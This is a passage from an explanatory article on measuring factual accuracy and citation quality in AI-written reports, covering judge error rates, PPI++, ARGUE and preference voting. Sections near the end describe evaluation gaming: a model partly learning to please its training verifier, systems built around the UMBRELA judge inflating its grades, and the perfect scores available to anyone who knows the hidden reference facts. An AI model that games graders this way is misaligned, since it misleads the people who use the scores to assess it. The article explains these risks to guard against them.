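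Comparing two models with one set of rates is riskier. Suppose 20% of model A's answers are faulty and 25% of model B's, but B's faults are subtler, so the judge catches 50% of A's and 30% of B's. With a false-alarm rate of 6% for both, the judge flags 14.8% of A's answers and 12% of B's. If the tester corrects both results with A's rates, the estimates are 20% for A and about 14% for B, so B wrongly appears better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, and the confidence interval did not reveal it.

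Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from a labeled sample of the texts being graded:

fault rate = fault rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all texts − flag rate in the sample)

The number λ determines how much the judge's flags can move the estimate, and software sets it to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. If 15% of the labeled sample is faulty, the judge flags 10% of the sample and 12% of all texts, and λ is 0.5, the estimated fault rate is 16%. A poor judge harms the estimate less here because the estimate depends mainly on human labels.

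Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays valid when the share of faulty texts differs between the labeled set and the set being graded. That is true as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. A tester who can label a random sample of the new texts doesn't need that assumption, so PPI++ seems the safer choice.

### New texts need new thresholds

Fiedler's measurements show how quickly the two rates can change. Two judges graded answers by two models to questions in mathematics and biology from the same benchmark:

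| Judge | Subject | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

A tester who had checked Gemma 4 only on mathematics would have trusted it far too much on Gemma 3's biology answers. Mistral Large may have done no better than guessing on those answers, since its interval for J included zero.

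A cut-off chosen on one dataset can also make an evaluator flag far too much on another. This happened when the single-prompt judge was applied to real medical notes with a cut-off chosen on constructed ones.

To set a new cut-off, the tester can start from the number of false alarms the reviewers have time to check. If they can handle 50 in every 1,000 sound texts, the tester collects, say, 200 sound texts of the new kind and picks a cut-off that flags no more than 10 of them. The tester then uses a separate batch of sound and faulty texts to measure how often the evaluator flags each kind, because the cut-off will look better than it is on the texts used to choose it. The tester needs to repeat this process whenever the judge, prompt or subject changes, or when there is a new version of the model that writes the answers.

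## Combining the checks and using the scores

An evaluator who knows how often each check is wrong can combine several into one evaluation. The evaluator should write the list of reference facts before anyone reads the answer, so that the answer can't influence the list. Quick checks should then come before slow ones, because a report full of invented references may not be worth an expert's time.

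| Output | Checks, in order | Best use of human time |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a document | List the facts in the source; look for each one in the summary; check the summary's claims against the source | Deciding which facts are critical |
| Report with citations | List the reference facts; look up references and links; compare claims with the cited pages; check important claims against other evidence; look for the reference facts; test the argument | Editing the list, reading the sources behind the main conclusion, judging the argument |
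| Proof | Compare the final answer with the key, if there is one; run a prover if the proof is formal; otherwise have a judge grade it several times with different prompts | Confirming that a formal statement matches the problem; reading steps that the judge flags or grades inconsistently |

Time spent on the list of reference facts is the most useful, because an evaluator can reuse the list for every report on the same question. Assessors at NIST took about an hour to edit a drafted list, which is less than seven minutes per report if the list is used for nine reports. Someone should also read a small random sample of the reports that pass everything, since no other step will reveal a fault that all the checks miss.

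### Two reports and one invented reference

Suppose two deep research agents write reports on the same question, and the evaluator has a list of 20 reference facts.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 38 of 40 | 51 of 60 |
| Factual precision | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reference facts included | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Factual recall | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0.56 | 0.82 |

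B scores much higher than A on F1, but it also contains nine false claims to A's two. A reader who copies one claim at random has a 15% chance of copying a false one from B, compared with 5% from A.

Suppose every claim has one citation, and one of B's true claims cites a paper that doesn't exist. The claim is still true, so precision, recall and F1 don't change. If the evaluator counts the claim as a failure, precision drops to 50/60 and F1 falls from 0.824 to 0.816.

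Adding a separate score for references can make the problem worse. Of B's 60 references, 59 exist, which gives a score of 0.98. Including this score with precision and recall raises B's plain average from 0.825 to 0.88, even though the new check exposed a fabrication.

A profile avoids this by reporting the scores separately, with the faults behind them. For B, it would include the three scores, the nine false claims, the four missing facts and the invented reference. An editor can work from that list, but it doesn't show which report is better, and someone choosing among fifty models needs a ranking.

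The evaluator can also fail any report that breaks certain rules, and rank only the rest. The rules might forbid invented references, false claims that the main advice depends on, and the omission of any vital fact. B fails because it contains an invented reference. A almost certainly fails too, since it leaves out 12 of the 20 facts and some of those are probably vital. B may be quicker to repair, but neither report is ready to use.

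A person has to confirm each failure under these rules. CiteAudit, the reference checker described earlier, wrongly flagged 5.2% of the sound references from real sources. If its errors were independent, a report with 60 sound references would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.948⁶⁰). It would average about three, which someone can look up in a few minutes. Under a rule against any invented reference, a longer reference list is also more likely to fail, so a developer could pass more often by having the model cite less. The evaluator therefore still has to count claims that need a citation and lack one.

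### Grading facts and citations together

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield et al., 2024) proposes a framework called ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation) that combines factual recall with citation support. An assessor writes each reference fact as a question with acceptable answers and links each answer to the documents in a fixed collection that support it.

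For the aspirin report, one question might be "Did aspirin change the rate of major bleeding?" The answer, that aspirin raised it, would link to the ASPREE paper on bleeding. The report gets credit for the fact only if a sentence gives this answer and cites a linked document. A sentence that gives the right answer but cites the mortality paper earns no recall and lowers precision.

ARGUE sorts the report's sentences as follows:

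| Sentence | Effect on precision |
|---|---|
| Gives a reference fact and cites a document that supports it | Rewarded |
| Cites a document that doesn't support it | Penalized |
| Needs a citation but has none | Penalized the first time the claim appears |
| Has a sound citation but contains no reference fact | Ignored |
| Needs no citation and has none | Ignored |
| States that some information is absent | Rewarded if the list includes that absence, otherwise penalized |

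Precision is the number of rewarded sentences divided by the number rewarded or penalized. Recall is the share of reference facts that the report gives with a valid citation.

Mayfield and colleagues' example is a 16-sentence report on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* took turns as the highest-grossing film. Five sentences earn a reward and the other eleven don't count, so precision is 5/5. Three of the five rewarded sentences state the same fact, that *Avatar* returned to cinemas in China, so the report covers only three of the five reference facts and recall is 0.6.

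A stricter assessor could dispute the perfect precision. One uncited sentence says that the studio re-released *Endgame* with additional content. The example leaves this sentence out of the score, apparently because it repeats a claim, but the cited sentences on the subject come later. Penalizing it would lower precision to 5/6.

A writer can't raise the score by padding a report with easy, well-cited facts, because extra sentences don't count. Repeating a reference fact can still raise it, since each repetition adds to precision. The assessor also has to open the source for every cited sentence that contains no reference fact to decide whether to ignore or penalize the sentence. Mayfield and colleagues expect this step to take the most time.

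The framework assumes that the documents are truthful. An evaluator who cares about truth has to check that separately.

### Automated versions of ARGUE

Auto-ARGUE, an open-source program, uses a language model to make ARGUE's judgments. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) calls it only partly automated because its published results relied on human-written reference facts. The paper presents a system that also generates the questions and answers.

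*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a report-writing track that combined manual and automatic grading. For reports of up to 2,000 characters, people did almost all of the grading. For reports of up to 10,000 characters, the organizers used Auto-ARGUE with lists that people had curated.

In this track, a sentence passes only if each of its citations supports it independently. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts ARGUE to reports that draw on video and other media, also tests one citation at a time. Neither method lets two sources combine to support a sentence.

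An ARGUE score can hide low recall, as an ordinary average does. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) gives results for eleven entries whose factual recall ranged from 0.25 to 0.34. The best entry had an overall ARGUE score of 0.81, although its reports contained only about a third of the reference facts. The entry with the highest citation precision, 0.93, had the lowest overall score, 0.31, so a reader who saw only one of these three measures could easily pick the wrong system.

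### Giving the voters evidence

Some designs add checks to the preference vote. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 360 reports that nine deep research agents wrote on 40 tasks.

A judge first scores each report alone against a rubric, mostly on whether it meets the task's requirements and supports its claims. The judge then compares reports in pairs on qualities such as reasoning and readability. At either stage, the judge can trigger a check of a claim that might change its verdict. A second model then reads the cited page, searches further if necessary and returns its findings.

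In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column but cited a study of a different technology. After the check, the judge lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5 and changed its rating of a rival report's advantage from slight to clear.

To test the whole method, a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without seeing which system had written them. The method agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs, whether or not the scoring used the results of the checks. A judge that only read both reports agreed with the reviewer on 67.

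The checks may not help much, but this test could hardly detect a benefit if there were one. The reviewer received the question, the two reports and definitions of the qualities to judge, but no findings about the sources. If the reviewer missed a bad citation, a judge that caught it could agree with the reviewer less often as a result. Agreement was in fact lowest on evidence, at 58.75%.

Wu and colleagues also had a model rewrite reports to make them better, worse or about equally good, and people confirmed the results. Their method recognized 80% of improvements but only 47.5% of deteriorations. These figures may be optimistic, because the team chose the cut-off using the same reports.

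The choice of weights can change which system ranks first. The team gives 30% to meeting the task's requirements, 30% to evidence, 20% to insight and 20% to readability. With these weights, ChatGPT's agent scored 83.1 and LongCat scored 82.6. LongCat did better on insight and worse on evidence, so if the weights on those two qualities were swapped, it would lead 82.3 to 81.9. Most readers would probably accept either set of weights. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, and that is another reason to look at the four separate scores as well as the total.

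This kind of evaluation uses many tokens. The team recorded 688 million for the nine systems, or about 1.9 million per report, not counting 1,422 requests with no usage record. In a simulation, comparing a new system with two existing systems instead of all six on each task cut the additional token use by 64% and changed the new system's score by only 0.3 points on average.

### Votes with critical errors and "both fail"

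Changing the instructions to voters takes much less work. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), three senior scholars compared answers from models trained to follow a framework of Islamic ethics. They could choose either answer, a tie or "both fail".

Their guidelines list errors to treat as especially severe, including fabricated references, invented quotations and scientific studies that don't exist. Such an error "will typically outweigh" an answer's good qualities, and "both fail" is appropriate if both answers contain one.

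This is weaker than a rule that fails a report. Under these guidelines, a scholar who knew about B's invented reference could still prefer B to A, because A omits so much. The "both fail" option, like "both bad" in SciArena, at least lets scholars report that neither answer is good enough to use. The scholars chose "both fail" in 14% to 19% of their judgments, depending on which models they were comparing.

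The three scholars differed widely in how often they chose "both fail". In one comparison, one scholar chose it 32% of the time, and the other two chose it 6% and 5% of the time. Agreement across all the labels was low (κ = 0.142). When the trained models competed with the original one, longer answers tended to win, although Sencar and colleagues note that they wanted fuller explanations.

A list of severe errors helps only if voters can recognize them, and an invented reference can look ordinary. The evaluator could look up the references first and show voters which ones don't exist. Voters would then know about B's invented paper before choosing between the two reports above.

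### What a model learns from the score

Developers also use scores to train models. Rewarding factual precision alone would encourage short, safe answers, like the earlier one-sentence answer about the size of ASPREE.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, tried to prevent this in summaries of hospital stays. A model wrote eight summaries for each set of patient records. A verifier, itself a language model, labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. The team then scored each summary:

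score = supported − 3 × contradicted − 0.5 × not addressed + 0.25 × min(claims, 12) − penalties

The penalties apply to repetition and to text about the summary itself. Here are three imaginary summaries with no penalties:

| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 8.5 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Z | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | −3.5 |

Precision alone would favor Y, the shortest summary, but the team's score favors X. A further rule discards any pair whose summaries differ by more than six claims, which rules out every pair containing Y because it has seven fewer claims than X or Z. The model can still learn from X and Z, which are equally long, if the verifier is confident enough that at least one claim in Z is contradicted.

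The team collected 1,513 such pairs and trained the model to make the better summary in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The verifier was poor at judging individual claims. Only about 29% of its more confident reports of a contradiction were correct, so the team relied on large differences between whole summaries.

On 120 new prompts from 20 patients, the trained model did better by two judges:

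| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, according to the verifier used for training | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Contradicted claims, according to GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| Supported claims per summary, according to GPT-4o | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Average length in characters | 1,855 | 2,159 |

The summaries became longer, so the improvement didn't come from shortening them. The gain was larger when measured by the verifier used for training than by the other judge, which suggests that the model partly learned to score well with that verifier. The two judges were given different evidence, which could also explain some of the gap.

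Two researchers in medical text generation then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them, making 100 judgments in total on each question. For faithfulness to the records, they preferred the trained model 56 times and the original 18 times, and the rest were ties or other responses. For preserving important information, the count was 47 to 20 in favor of the trained model. The two agreed on only 58% to 64% of the pairs, and Liu and colleagues point out that neither was a practicing clinician.

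To test the controls, the team trained other versions of the model without them. These versions had slightly more contradicted claims according to GPT-4o (8.6% compared with 7.4%), fewer supported claims and about five times as much repetition. The experiment removed the length limit and the penalties together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The benefit was much smaller on records from 1,000 other patients, where GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. The training score also counts claims regardless of their importance. A summary can have twelve supported claims and still leave out a drug allergy. Adding a list of critical facts to the score would address that, but someone would have to make the list for each patient.

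Instead of training the model, the developer could generate eight summaries each time and use the verifier to pick the best. This lowered GPT-4o's rate to 8.3%, a smaller improvement than training achieved, and each final summary required generating and checking eight drafts.

### Systems built around the judge

A developer can also exploit a judge without training a model on its scores. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment with UMBRELA, a judge that labels how relevant documents are to a question. The experimenters added a step to existing search systems that moved the documents UMBRELA labeled most relevant to the top of the rankings. They then used UMBRELA to grade those same rankings.

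In earlier tests, UMBRELA ranked search systems much as people did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. When systems included judges as components, τ fell to 0.63 overall and 0.38 among the top ten. A judge that performs well in validation can therefore become unreliable once developers use it to improve their systems.

Dietz et al. use Auto-ARGUE to study how much a system can gain from knowing an evaluation's secrets. The reference facts are an obvious secret to protect. A developer who had the list of 20 facts for the two reports could get a perfect score by having a model write one cited sentence for each, even if the agent hadn't learned to find anything. In ARGUE, only the assessor may know the list.

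Developers need scores while they improve a system, so an evaluator can give them one set of questions and keep another hidden for the final grading, which uses a different judge. If the system improves on the open questions but not on the hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the open test.
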